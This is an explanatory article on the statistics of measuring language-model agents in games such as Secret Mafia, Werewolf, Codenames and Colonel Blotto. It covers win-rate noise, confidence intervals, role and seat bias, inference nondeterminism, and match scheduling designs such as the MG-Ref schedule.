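# Measuring Language-Model Agents in Competitive Games: Noisy Outcomes, Small Samples and Confidence Intervals

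## What a win rate from repeated matches estimates

A language-model agent is a language model together with the prompts, memory and code it uses to play. Developers and benchmark builders increasingly measure such agents by having them play each other and counting wins. Games appeal partly because, as Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues argue in *Game Arena* (2026), a fixed set of test questions distinguishes models less well once scores approach the maximum, and the questions may leak into training data. A game gets harder as the opponents improve, and it ends in a win, loss or draw that needs no judge. Models on their platform, Kaggle Game Arena, play chess, poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf.

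The outcome of any one match depends on skill, but also on the opponents, the role or seat the agent happened to get, and chance in the text that the models generate. Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent, one with an old prompt and one with a new prompt, and plays 30 matches with each. The old version wins 15 and the new version wins 18. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is better, because even if both versions would win exactly half their matches in the long run, two runs of 30 would finish at least three wins apart, in one direction or the other, about 52% of the time.

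### How an agent plays a match

Many of these tests run on TextArena, an open-source collection of text games (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It had 57 games at its first release and 74 by the time of publication. Its interface follows OpenAI Gym, a common standard in reinforcement learning. A simulator holds the full state of the match, including information hidden from the players. On each turn, it sends the player's agent an observation, which is a text describing the part of the state that player may know. The agent passes the observation to its model and returns a text of its own, the action. The simulator parses the action, updates the state and moves on to the next turn. Each player receives a single reward at the end of the match, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

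On the first night of a Mafia match, for instance, an agent playing as Player 5 may receive a text that gives its role, names its teammate and lists the players it can choose as a victim. It replies with a player's number in square brackets. Several days of accusation and voting may follow, but a win rate uses only one number per player from the whole match.

### The MindGames competition

The largest public record of such matches comes from MindGames, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which ran on TextArena. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' paper, reports that 76 teams submitted 944 agents and that the released logs cover 29,571 matches. The first stage, an open ladder that ran from July to October 2025, accounts for 25,307 of them. Teams could repair and re-enter their agents at any time, and the organisers added their own baseline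 agents to keep the queue moving. For the final stage, the organisers froze the qualified teams' submissions, reset all ratings and counted only new matches, 4,264 in the released data. An "Efficient" division was limited to open-weight models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and an "Unlimited" division accepted any model.

The agents played four games. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, two players each secretly divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields, and whoever commits more troops to a battlefield takes it. A player wins a round by taking most of the battlefields, and the match by winning most of the rounds.

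In the three-player Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, players alternate between chatting openly and privately choosing whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. In each pair, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other earns none. The player with the highest total after the last round wins.

In Codenames, two teams of two compete on a board of 25 words. Each team's spymaster knows which words belong to which team and gives a one-word clue and a number, and the operative guesses. The first team to find all its words wins, and a team that picks the "assassin" word loses at once.

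Secret Mafia is a social deduction game, in which an informed minority hides its roles from an uninformed majority that tries to find it. Its six players are two Mafia, one Doctor, one Detective and two Villagers. Each night the Mafia choose a victim while the Doctor and Detective act in secret, and each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The Mafia win once they equal or outnumber the others, who win by eliminating both Mafia. Results vary so much that one team, Odyssean, left the game out of its local evaluation, the private matches a developer runs to choose between versions of an agent.

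### A match as a weighted coin flip

The observed win rate is the share of played matches that the agent won. The true win rate is the share the agent would win over unlimited matches under the same conditions. The observed rate estimates the true rate, which can't be observed directly.

The simplest statistical model treats each match as the flip of a weighted coin that lands on "win" with probability p, the true win rate. The number of wins in a fixed number of matches then follows a binomial distribution. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) makes this assumption for each line-up of models in Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of Mafia decided by one discussion and one vote.

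The noise in the estimate follows in a few steps. Write 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A single match then has mean p, and because 0 and 1 are their own squares, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent matches add up, so the number of wins in n matches has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the wins by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true win rate:

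SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since p is unknown, we substitute the observed rate. Over a few dozen matches or more, the observed rate roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true rate, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where the 95% margin is 0.98/√n.

| Matches | Standard error (percentage points) | Rough 95% margin (percentage points) |
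|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | ±31 |
| 30 | 9.1 | ±18 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±10 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many matches. The first row is only a rough guide, because the bell curve fits poorly at 10 matches and an agent that won all ten would get a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval and some other methods avoid this zero error.

In the competition, Team CerebrAI's final Secret Mafia agent won 41 of 50 matches, or 82%. The formula gives a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/50), about 5.4 points, so the rough 95% range runs from 71% to 93%. The formula can also be used to check reported intervals. Team GB reported that its Colonel Blotto agent won 78.4% of 1,000 matches, with a 95% interval from 77.4% to 79.4%, a margin of 1.0 point. For 1,000 independent matches at that win rate, the formula gives a margin of about 2.6 points. Reducing it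 to 1.0 would take more than 6,000 independent matches. Either the team calculated its interval differently or the interval understates the noise.

The coin model assumes that p stays the same from match to match and that one result does not influence the next. Matches can still differ. If the simulator draws roles and opponents at random each time, p is the agent's average chance of winning over all the possible draws. But if a developer rewrites an agent halfway through a ladder, the matches before and after the change need separate values of p, which is one good reason to freeze submissions before a final. Memory across matches causes a subtler problem. Team STARS's agent drew lessons from each finished match and used them in its later reasoning, so its chance of winning could drift over the matches being counted.

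### What the 95% refers to

The range from 71% to 93% is a 95% confidence interval. Over very many repeated experiments, the method used to compute it gives ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time, provided every assumption behind the calculation holds. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Most people instead read the interval as a 95% chance that the true win rate lies between those two numbers. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations by Greenland and colleagues (2016), lists this reading as a common fallacy.

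In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey and colleagues trace the mistake to applying a probability that holds before the matches to the interval calculated afterward. Before the matches, the developer knows that the interval they will produce has a 95% chance of covering the true win rate. Once the matches are over and the interval has fixed ends, the theory gives no probability for that particular interval. They suggest that "coverage procedure" would have been a more accurate name. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found the misreading in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

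A developer who wants the probability that a particular interval contains the true win rate must also assume how plausible each win rate was before any matches were played. Statisticians call that assumption a prior and the resulting interval a credible interval. In one of their analyses, Costa and Vicente treat every win rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible beforehand, which turns k wins in n matches into an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 57 wins in 100 matches, the estimate is 56.9%, so with this many matches the prior barely changes the result.

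A 95% confidence interval from one run will contain the observed win rate of a second run of the same length only about 83% of the time, because the second run has noise of its own. A developer who repeats a test and gets a win rate outside the first interval has not necessarily broken anything.

### Noise and bias

Playing more matches reduces only the random error in a win rate. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement. Users generally assume that it averages out to zero. Systematic error is the component that stays constant or varies predictably over the repeats. For win rates, these two errors can be called noise and bias, and the standard error measures only the noise.

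In Mini-Mafia, the win rate depends on speaking order. Over 14,000 matches, Costa and Vicente found that the player in the Mafia role won 35.4% of the time overall, but 41.5% when that player spoke last. If a developer's test script always put the Mafia player last, while the real competition shuffled the order, the measured win rate would be biased upward by about six points. After 30 matches, the bias would be hard to detect because the margin of error is about 18 points either way. After 1,000 matches, the interval would run from roughly 38% to 44% and exclude the overall rate. That interval is valid for Mafia players who speak last, but the developer needs the win rate under shuffled order.

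MindGames also had biases. During the open ladder, agents could inflate their ratings by beating weak baseline agents that were always online, and for the final stage Wang and colleagues concentrated the matches among the teams' own agents. A worse problem remained in Secret Mafia. The top agent in the Efficient division, from team RLGaming, won 73% of its 130 matches, but at least one opponent submitted an invalid action in 129 of the 130. The organisers use the term "error-survival confound" for rankings that reward outlasting other agents' errors rather than playing well. Ten times as many matches against the same opponents would have reduced the margin of error around 73% but would not have removed this confound.

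### One opponent pool, one set of rules

Even without any bias, a true win rate depends on the opponents as well as the agent. Costa and Vicente had ten models play the Mafia role against five fixed sets of opponents, with 100 matches for each pairing. Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 matches against GPT-4.1 Mini and 15 against Grok 3 Mini. Noise cannot explain a 42-point gap at that sample size. Claude Opus 4.1's average win rate across all five sets of opponents was 37%, but it rises to 43% if Grok 3 Mini is excluded.

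The ranking of two agents may also change with the opponent. In the Mafia role, Grok 3 Mini won 14 matches against DeepSeek V3.1, while DeepSeek V3.1 won 30 against itself. Against GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini won 49 and DeepSeek V3.1 won 40. The first gap is hard to attribute to chance, but the second could be due to chance, so the results only hint at a reversal.

The same caution applies to the MindGames tables. CerebrAI's 82% win rate in Secret Mafia and RLGaming's 73% came against different opponents. CerebrAI played in the Unlimited division, whose pool included the organisers' baseline agents, while RLGaming's agent played other small-model entries. Wang and colleagues advise against comparing results from the two divisions directly.

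An agent's win rate depends on the rules of the game as well as on its opponents. In MindGames, an illegal clue in Codenames ended the match at once, while an invalid choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma counted as "cooperate". In2AI's small-model agent played 69 Codenames matches in the final stage, and 34 of them ended early because an opponent gave an illegal clue. If the organisers had allowed a second attempt at the clue, In2AI's true win rate would very likely have been different, but nobody can tell from the existing results whether it would have been higher or lower. The number of players also matters. When three equally strong agents compete for one win, each wins a third of the matches on average, so a 45% win rate is strong in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma but weak in two-player Colonel Blotto.

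A win rate also does not carry over from an agent to the model inside it. Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt, which explained the game in about 800 words, with a 12-word one. The models' deception scores under the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.5 ± 0.2. The prompt is part of the agent, so changing it in effect made each model a different agent with its own true win rate.

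## Why social deduction games need so many matches

At the same true win rate, single win-or-loss results are no noisier in social deduction games than in other games. The variance of one result is p(1 − p), where p is the true win rate, and it never exceeds 0.25 in any game. At a true win rate of 50%, 100 matches of Secret Mafia therefore give the same standard error as 100 matches of Colonel Blotto. Developers often describe social deduction games as noisier, which is misleading for win rates. Team Odyssean, for example, left out Secret Mafia because of its "high stochasticity".

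The games differ in how much one agent's skill affects the result. An agent makes half of the decisions in Colonel Blotto, but in Secret Mafia it shares the match with five other players and may be eliminated before it has done anything. Suppose a better prompt would raise an agent's win rate by 12 points in Colonel Blotto but by only 5 points in Secret Mafia. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a conventional 5% significance test, the developer would need about 270 matches per version in Colonel Blotto and about 1,570 in Secret Mafia. The number of matches needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect 2.4 times smaller takes almost six times as many matches. A later section derives the formula.

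### The village's chances under random voting

A useful baseline is the win rate each side would have if nobody had any skill. Secret Mafia begins at night with two Mafia players and a village of four. The baseline ignores the special powers of the Doctor and Detective and assumes that each day's vote removes one living player at random.

The first night kill leaves two Mafia and three villagers, so the first vote removes a Mafia member with probability 2/5. If it removes a villager instead, two Mafia face two villagers and the Mafia win immediately. After a correct vote, the next night kill leaves one Mafia member and two villagers, and the second vote succeeds with probability 1/3. The village has to get both votes right:

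2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13%

One wrong vote ends the match. The Mafia win the other 87%.

So 50% is the wrong baseline for an agent's win rate. An agent that draws its role at random is Mafia in a third of its matches and wins 13/15 of them. It is on the village side in the other two-thirds and wins 2/15 of those. Its overall win rate is 17/45, or about 38%. More generally, if the village wins a share v of all matches, equally strong agents will average a win rate of 1/3 + v/3.

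The baseline also depends heavily on the voting rule. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated an eight-player game with two werewolves and no communication, and villagers won only 1.2% of 100,000 matches. If one random player left the game every day, the calculation above would give villagers a win rate of 8/35, or about 23%. Villagers do much worse in the simulation because each player votes separately, the werewolves never vote for each other, and a player leaves only if more than half the votes agree. If the first night kill succeeds, removing a werewolf the next day takes votes from at least four of the five remaining villagers, each choosing among six candidates. The chance of this is about 0.3% for each werewolf. Most early days pass without anyone leaving, while the werewolves keep killing. The 1.2% is therefore a baseline for uncoordinated votes under a majority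 rule, and does not apply to games that force a removal every day.

Bailis and colleagues also ran the simulation with a Seer, Werewolf's equivalent of the Detective, who investigates one player each night. They report that the villagers won 100% of matches when the Seer announced every werewolf it found and the villagers always believed it. Their published rules cannot produce quite that result, because a random night kill removes the Seer before its first investigation in about 15% of matches, and the villagers then vote at random again. Even so, the contrast with random voting shows how much the outcome depends on whether information spreads and whether the other players trust it.

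Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, studied how large the informed minority, the Mafia, must be for the two sides to have comparable chances of winning. Without detectives, a Mafia of about the square root of the number of players is enough. When k players are alive, a Mafia member survives a random vote with probability (k − 1)/k. Two players leave in each cycle of day and night, so the member's chance of surviving every vote in a match that starts with R players is roughly proportional to 1/√R. The Mafia therefore needs about √R members for one of them to be likely to last to the end. With detectives, the village gathers information about as fast as players leave, and the Mafia must be a fixed share of all the players to have a comparable chance.

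*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) found that the main theorem fails under its stated conditions, but confirmed the conclusion with a recursive formula. These results concern large groups, but win rates for six players are easy to calculate exactly. Under random removal, a single Mafia member would win 53% of matches, and two would win 87%.

### How little one player can change

The random-voting model also gives a rough idea of how much difference one good player makes. Suppose the simulator draws one ballot at random each day and removes the player named on it. If everyone votes at random, the village still wins 2/15 of matches. Now suppose one agent always knows who the Mafia are. Whenever it is on the village side, it votes for one of them, but it cannot persuade anyone else.

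On the first day the agent casts one of five ballots, and its knowledge raises the chance of a correct removal from 40% to 52%. On the second day it casts one of three, and the chance rises from 33% to 56%. But the agent has a 1/4 chance of dying on the first night and, if it survives, a 1/3 chance of dying on the second, so the village's win rate rises only from 13% to 22%. The agent is on the village side in two-thirds of its matches, so its overall win rate rises from 38% to 44%. Even though the agent has gone from knowing nothing about the other players' roles to knowing all of them, detecting this six-point gain with 80% power would take about 1,100 matches per version.

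Early deaths are also visible in the MindGames data. The logs contain a record for each player who completed at least one turn. With six players per match, the 882 Secret Mafia matches of the final stage would have produced 5,292 records if every player had completed a turn, but *MINDGAMES* reports 4,716. In about 11% of cases, an agent was assigned a seat but never completed a turn, for instance because the Mafia killed it on the first night. The agent's skill could not have affected those results.

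Real agents can persuade as well as vote, and one that persuades three others controls four votes, so a large improvement can still show up in a small test. Team Phoebus split its agent into one part that assessed the situation and another that chose the action. Its win rate rose from 15% with minimal prompts to 70%. It rose from 8.3% to 75% on the village side and from 25% to 62.5% on the Mafia side. These percentages are consistent with 20 matches per version, 12 in the village and 8 as Mafia. The village change, from 1 win in 12 to 9 in 12, is very unlikely to be chance. The Mafia change, from 2 in 8 to 5 in 8, is much weaker evidence, since a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten without any real improvement.

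The differences between strong general-purpose models are smaller. In the Werewolf results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of eight models and GPT-5 mini came last. The same two models are 800 points apart in the platform's chess ratings, so the stronger player should score about 99%. In Werewolf, they are 151 points apart on the same kind of scale, which gives an expected score of about 70%. The platform's preferred Werewolf rating is expressed as a difference in win rate, and on that rating first and last place are only about 7 percentage points apart. Some of this narrowing may occur because the models really are closer in social deduction than in chess, so the comparison does not cleanly measure dilution. Whatever the cause, an evaluation needs more matches to distinguish models this close together.

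The platform needed its 31,472 Werewolf matches to get a consistent ranking. The full set contained no loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but samples of 1,000 matches contained about two on average.

### The role draw

The role draw, the seating, the other agents and the text that the models generate all affect the result of a match. The variance of a win-or-loss result, p(1 − p), already includes all of these effects, so together they cannot contribute more than 0.25. A developer who controls one of these factors can remove its share of the variance.

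The role draw can account for a large part of the variation in results. *MINDGAMES* compares each agent's win rate in a role with its average over all roles. In Codenames, the differences centre on zero. In Secret Mafia, agents consistently did better than their own average as Mafia and tended to do worse as Detective, Doctor or Villager. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to the structure of the game rather than to sampling noise, which is consistent with the random-voting calculation. Invalid actions may widen the gap, since removing a villager for repeated invalid votes helps the Mafia as much as a night kill.

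RLGaming's agent in the Unlimited division won far more often as Mafia than as a Villager. The team's improvements raised its Villager win rate from 16% to 60%, while its Mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. The team's overall win rates of 52% at the start (from 16% and 88%) and 78% at the end (from 60% and 96%) weight the two roles equally, but Secret Mafia has twice as many village seats as Mafia seats. If the agent's Villager win rates also held for the Doctor and Detective, assigning roles in that proportion would give overall win rates of about 40% and 72%.

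For the early version, we can work out how much of the noise comes from roles. At an overall win rate of 40%, the variance of one match is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The part due to the role draw is the chance of being Mafia, times the chance of not being Mafia, times the squared gap between the two win rates:

1/3 × 2/3 × (0.88 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.115

The role draw accounts for almost half of the total variance. In 30 matches the agent would be Mafia 10 times on average, but any number from 5 to 15 would be unsurprising. Three extra Mafia draws would raise its expected win rate by about 7 percentage points. For the improved version, whose two win rates are closer together, the role draw accounts for only about 14% of the variance. Fixing the number of matches per role removes this source of noise.

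### Rules that favour one side

The Mafia had the advantage in MindGames, but the village won most Werewolf matches under the standard eight-player rules that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first tried. The Seer could reveal itself immediately and the Doctor could protect it every night, and the werewolves had no good way to counter this. To test rule changes, the researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats under pseudonyms for 500 matches per rule set.

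| Rule set | Village win rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 73.4% | ±3.9 |
| Doctor cannot protect itself | 72.4% | ±3.9 |
| As above, with a fixed speaking and voting order, and no removal after a tie | 60.6% | ±4.3 |
| As above, but with a rotating order, and the Doctor cannot protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% | ±4.3 |

The fall in the village's win rate from 73.4% to 56.7% is far too large to be noise. So is the 11.8-point drop between the second and third rule sets, although that step changed both the order of play and the treatment of ties, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The difference between two win rates measured over 500 matches each has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the first change (1.0 point) and the last (3.9 points) could both be chance. The final rules still favour the village slightly, at least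 when this model plays itself. The researchers note that the exact win rates would vary with the model.

A developer who compares results across rule sets has to allow for these shifts. Two of the eight players are werewolves, so equally strong agents have an average win rate of 1/4 + v/2, where v is again the village's win rate. The rule changes would lower that average from about 62% to 53% without any agent getting worse.

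*Werewolf Arena* also aimed for balance, and reports that all but one of its models won between 40% and 60% of their self-play matches as villagers. Each model played only five such matches, so this range means two or three wins. A village with a true win rate of 25% would win two or three matches out of five about a third of the time. Similar results from five models are better evidence than a result from one, but they still come from only 25 matches.

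The informed side can also be the harder one to play. In the board game Secret Hitler, a liberal majority tries to identify a secret team of fascists. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) found that models did particularly badly as fascists. They failed to keep up their deception and often revealed hidden information by accident, and their matches were about 40% shorter than matches between humans. Evaluators therefore have to measure the balance between roles for each game and each group of agents.

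### Seats and speaking order

Two agents with the same role can still face different tasks because of where they sit. Speaking last helped the Mafia player in Mini-Mafia, as the previous section described, but speaking first seems to help in other settings. *When Order Matters* (2026) had one strong agent and two weak ones debate in turn. The strong agent's influence on the final majority answer was 21 points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. The two results do not contradict each other, because a debate has no hidden roles and influence over an answer is not a win rate. However, they suggest that a developer cannot guess the direction of the effect in a new game.

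Earlier work on Werewolf had found that models tended to choose the first or last option in a list early in the game, so Bailis and colleagues shuffled the names in the prompt before every vote and special action. They also let agents bid for the next turn to speak, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the match-up between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round on average and Gemini werewolves 1.75 times. With bidding, speaking order depends partly on how the agent plays instead of only on luck.

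### Teammates and opponents

An agent in Secret Mafia has one teammate when it is Mafia and three when it is in the village. Those teammates can make a strong agent lose by voting badly, or let a weak one win without contributing anything.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated how a Werewolf team's win rate would change if one model replaced another in a given role. Putting in Gemini 3 Pro Preview helped in every role, whichever model it replaced. The value of Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on the model it replaced. They also tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of models by how well each pair did together, but even with more than 31,000 matches, the results were too close to support a confident ranking.

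The mix of models can also give roles away. In the ten matches between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one model played all the villagers and the other played all the werewolves. GPT-4 wrote longer and more formal messages, and both models seemed able to identify the other team by this difference in style. GPT-4's werewolves also spoke more often than Gemini's, which gave the Gemini villagers more chances to spot them. A villager can therefore find the werewolves by recognising another model's writing, without detecting any deception. Ten matches are too few to show how much this affects win rates, but always giving every seat on one side to the same agent will probably bias the results somewhat.

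### Sampling and model serving

Two matches with the same roles, seats and agents will usually differ. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In Mafia, one different word in an early accusation becomes part of every other agent's next prompt and can change the rest of the match.

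A model often produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely token and should in principle give the same text every time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the text can depend on whether the server processes the prompt alone or in a batch with other requests.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one scores higher.

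Rounding makes the results vary only when the server adds the numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation is often repeatable for a given batch, but that the batch changes with the traffic on the server. A different batch size can change the order in which the software adds the numbers. A developer who sends the same prompt twice cannot control which other requests arrive with it. Fixing the random seed removes the randomness in sampling but not this variation.

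Measurements of its size vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several models, types of graphics processor and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The models varied by similar amounts, and the paper concludes that differences between their benchmark scores are more likely to reflect the models' underlying probabilities or the length of their answers. For games, this suggests that small numerical differences will rarely change a forced move but are more likely to affect an open discussion, where many next words are plausible.

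Some researchers already repeat their tests for this reason. In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) ran every puzzle five times at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran the same tests under 12 hardware and software configurations and measured instability by the spread in accuracy. A developer could similarly run an agent several times on a fixed set of game positions to see how often its vote changes when the prompt stays the same.

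Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise may also change the agent's true win rate, because temperature affects how the agent plays. In2AI entered Colonel Blotto agents labelled with temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, and they won 57 and 53 of their 64 matches respectively. That gap is well within the noise, so we can't tell from these results which setting is better. If an agent will compete at a temperature of 1.0, the developer should test it at 1.0.

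Serving noise that is independent from match to match averages out, but a lasting change on the provider's side introduces bias. If a developer tests the old version of an agent one week and the new version the next, and the provider updates the underlying model in between, the measured difference between the two versions includes the effect of the update.

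## Arranging roles, seats, opponents and random seeds

A developer can remove some of the noise and bias by planning the matches in advance. For example, if matches of the old and new versions alternate over the same hours, a provider's update during that time affects both versions about equally. Developers can plan roles, seats, opponents and the simulator's random numbers in a similar way.

### Role quotas

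RLGaming's early Secret Mafia agent won 88% of its matches as Mafia and 16% on the village side, so the role draw caused about half of the variance in its results. The 88% is partly inferred, because *MINDGAMES* gives the Mafia win rate only as a range, 88% to 96%, across all versions of the agent. Averaging 88% with the early version's reported Villager win rate of 16% gives 52%, which matches its reported average, while using 96% would give 56%.

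A quota fixes the number of matches in each role in advance. In a test of 30 matches, the agent would play exactly 10 as Mafia and 20 on the village side. The role draw then adds no noise, and only the variance within each role remains:

1/3 × 0.88 × 0.12 + 2/3 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.125

The variance was 0.24 with random roles, so 52 matches with quotas give as precise an estimate as 100 without them. In a test of 30 matches, quotas reduce the standard error from 8.9 to 6.5 percentage points.

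Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and it needs its own standard error. The formula for a single weighted coin would still give 8.9 points, because it treats the roles as random. If role r makes up a share w of the seats, and the agent wins a share p of its n matches in that role, then

SE = √( sum over roles of w² p(1 − p) / n )

The quotas don't have to match the shares of the seats. A developer who wants to compare the two sides could play 15 matches on each, and the standard error of the overall win rate would rise only to 6.9 points. The developer would then need to weight the two role-conditioned win rates by their shares of the seats, 1/3 and 2/3, because a plain average would give 52% instead of 40%. *MINDGAMES* recommends keeping roles in the game's own proportions and reporting role-conditioned win rates alongside the overall one.

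Some simulators don't let the developer assign roles. In that case, weighting the win rates for each role after the matches recovers most of the gain from assigning them, unless some role has only a few matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make a similar correction to their Werewolf results. They assign roles at random and score each model separately in each role, because a raw win rate mixes skill with luck in role assignment.

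The saving from role quotas depends on the square of the gap between the roles' win rates. In Codenames, where the gaps centre on zero, quotas save almost nothing, although they still prevent a very uneven assignment of roles in a short test. On the open ladder, where some agents had played as few as eight Codenames matches, the Red team's spymaster role was assigned slightly too often. Assignment was much more even in the final stage among agents with at least 30 matches.

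### The MG-Ref schedule

The MindGames organisers have published a complete plan of this kind, MG-Ref, which lets a developer test a new agent offline against agents from the 2025 final.

The organisers first chose opponents from the top-ranked agents in the Efficient division that rarely made invalid actions, taking three for Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames and four for Secret Mafia. The four Secret Mafia agents forfeited between 0% and 9% of their matches in the final, compared with 33% for one lower-ranked entry. Using reliable opponents makes it harder for a new agent to win merely because its opponents make errors. The opponents are frozen, so a test next year will use the same ones.

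The schedule then combines opponents, seats and, in Codenames, roles so that each combination occurs equally often.

| Game | Matches | How the schedule divides them | Rough 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 30 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | ±18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 36 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 orders of the opponents × 2 repeats | ±16 |
| Codenames | 36 | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | ±16 |
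| Secret Mafia | 96 | 4 choices of duplicated opponent × 6 seats × 4 repeats | ±10 |

Secret Mafia needs six players, but the new agent and the four frozen ones fill only five seats. In each match, one frozen agent therefore plays two seats, and the schedule rotates which agent does so.

Each match also has a fixed random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its random draws. The seed is a starting value for the game plus the match number, so the Secret Mafia seeds run from 40,000 to 40,095. The simulator shuffles the roles with a random number generator that other parts of the program also use and could change its sequence, so the software resets the generator immediately before each match.

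After each match, the software updates the new agent's rating and leaves the opponents' ratings unchanged, so two developers who test different agents months apart measure them on the same scale. The output also includes win rates for each role and error counts for each side.

The Secret Mafia schedule balances seats exactly but not roles, which come from the seeded shuffle. An agent would be Mafia in 32 of the 96 matches on average, but any count from 23 to 41 would be unsurprising. Since the seeds are fixed, every agent that plays the unaltered schedule should get the same roles, so comparisons between agents stay fair. The overall win rate could still be too high or too low. If the seeds gave 37 Mafia matches, an agent like RLGaming's early version would score almost 4 points too high, unless the developer reweighted the roles.

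A more serious limitation is that only five agents play in the Secret Mafia matches. The organisers suggest that stable ratings need a pool of more than 15 active agents. They advise treating an MG-Ref rating in this game as a local estimate of performance against the other four agents, and reporting the error counts before the rating.

### Mirrored matches

In chess, White has a small advantage from moving first, so each pair of models on Kaggle Game Arena plays 20 games with each colour. When free to choose an opening, the models kept playing the Sicilian Defence. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every game starts from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

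The first-move advantage can be larger in other games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extends Game Arena to ten games, including Dark Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. The first player won 61.6% of 2,424 Dark Hex matches, so a developer who always let the new agent move first would overstate its win rate by roughly 12 points. Having each agent move first in half the matches removes this bias but reduces the variance by only about 5%.

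In card games, a developer can repeat the same deals as well as swap the seats. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use duplicate poker, a standard method in computer poker tournaments. They shuffle the decks for a sequence of 100 hands in advance and have two models play the sequence twice. The models swap seats for the second run, so each plays the hands the other held in the first.

Suppose agent A wins x chips with a certain set of cards, and agent B wins y chips with the same cards in the replay. Since B's gain is A's loss, A's net result over both runs is x − y. A lucky deal raises both x and y and largely cancels out. If each result has variance σ² and the two have correlation ρ, their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, or 2σ² − 2ρσ². Averaged over n deals, this becomes

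Var(difference) = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0, replaying the deals gains nothing. With ρ = 0.5, it halves the number of deals needed for the same precision.

The formula also applies when a developer plays two versions of an agent through the same list of seeds, so that both get the same role and seat in each match. A paired test can then use the correlation between their results. For two copies of RLGaming's early agent, sharing the role draw alone would give a ρ of 0.48, the role draw's share of the variance. Role quotas remove the same variance, so if a developer already uses them, shared seeds help only by fixing other things, such as which opponent gets which role.

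Plomecka and colleagues measured how much mirroring improves precision. Their system plays both seat orders under the same seed. If only one half of a pair has been scheduled, the missing half stays on the system's list even when no other matches between those two models are needed. Treating the two halves as a unit in the analysis narrowed the confidence intervals by 10% in poker and by 12% in a bargaining game where two players divide items without knowing how much the other values them. Because the number of matches needed is inversely proportional to the square of the interval's width, the same precision takes about 19% fewer matches in poker and 22% fewer in the bargaining game. In the combined ratings over all ten games, the average interval was 13.8 points wide with or without this grouping.

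The gains are modest because the two runs soon diverge. In duplicate poker, the cards stay the same, but the betting changes when one model raises where the other called. The models also see a record of every earlier hand in the sequence, including both players' cards. By the fiftieth hand, they have seen their opponents play differently in the two runs and may expect different things from them. In Secret Mafia, the replay keeps the same roles and seats, but the runs diverge from the first message, and the accusations and votes may differ.

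### What a seed leaves random

A seed determines the deck, the board or the roles, but the model's text still varies with sampling and with the provider's servers. Two runs of MG-Ref with the same seeds have the same seating, role assignments and match order. Their win rates will usually differ because the conversations are not reproduced.

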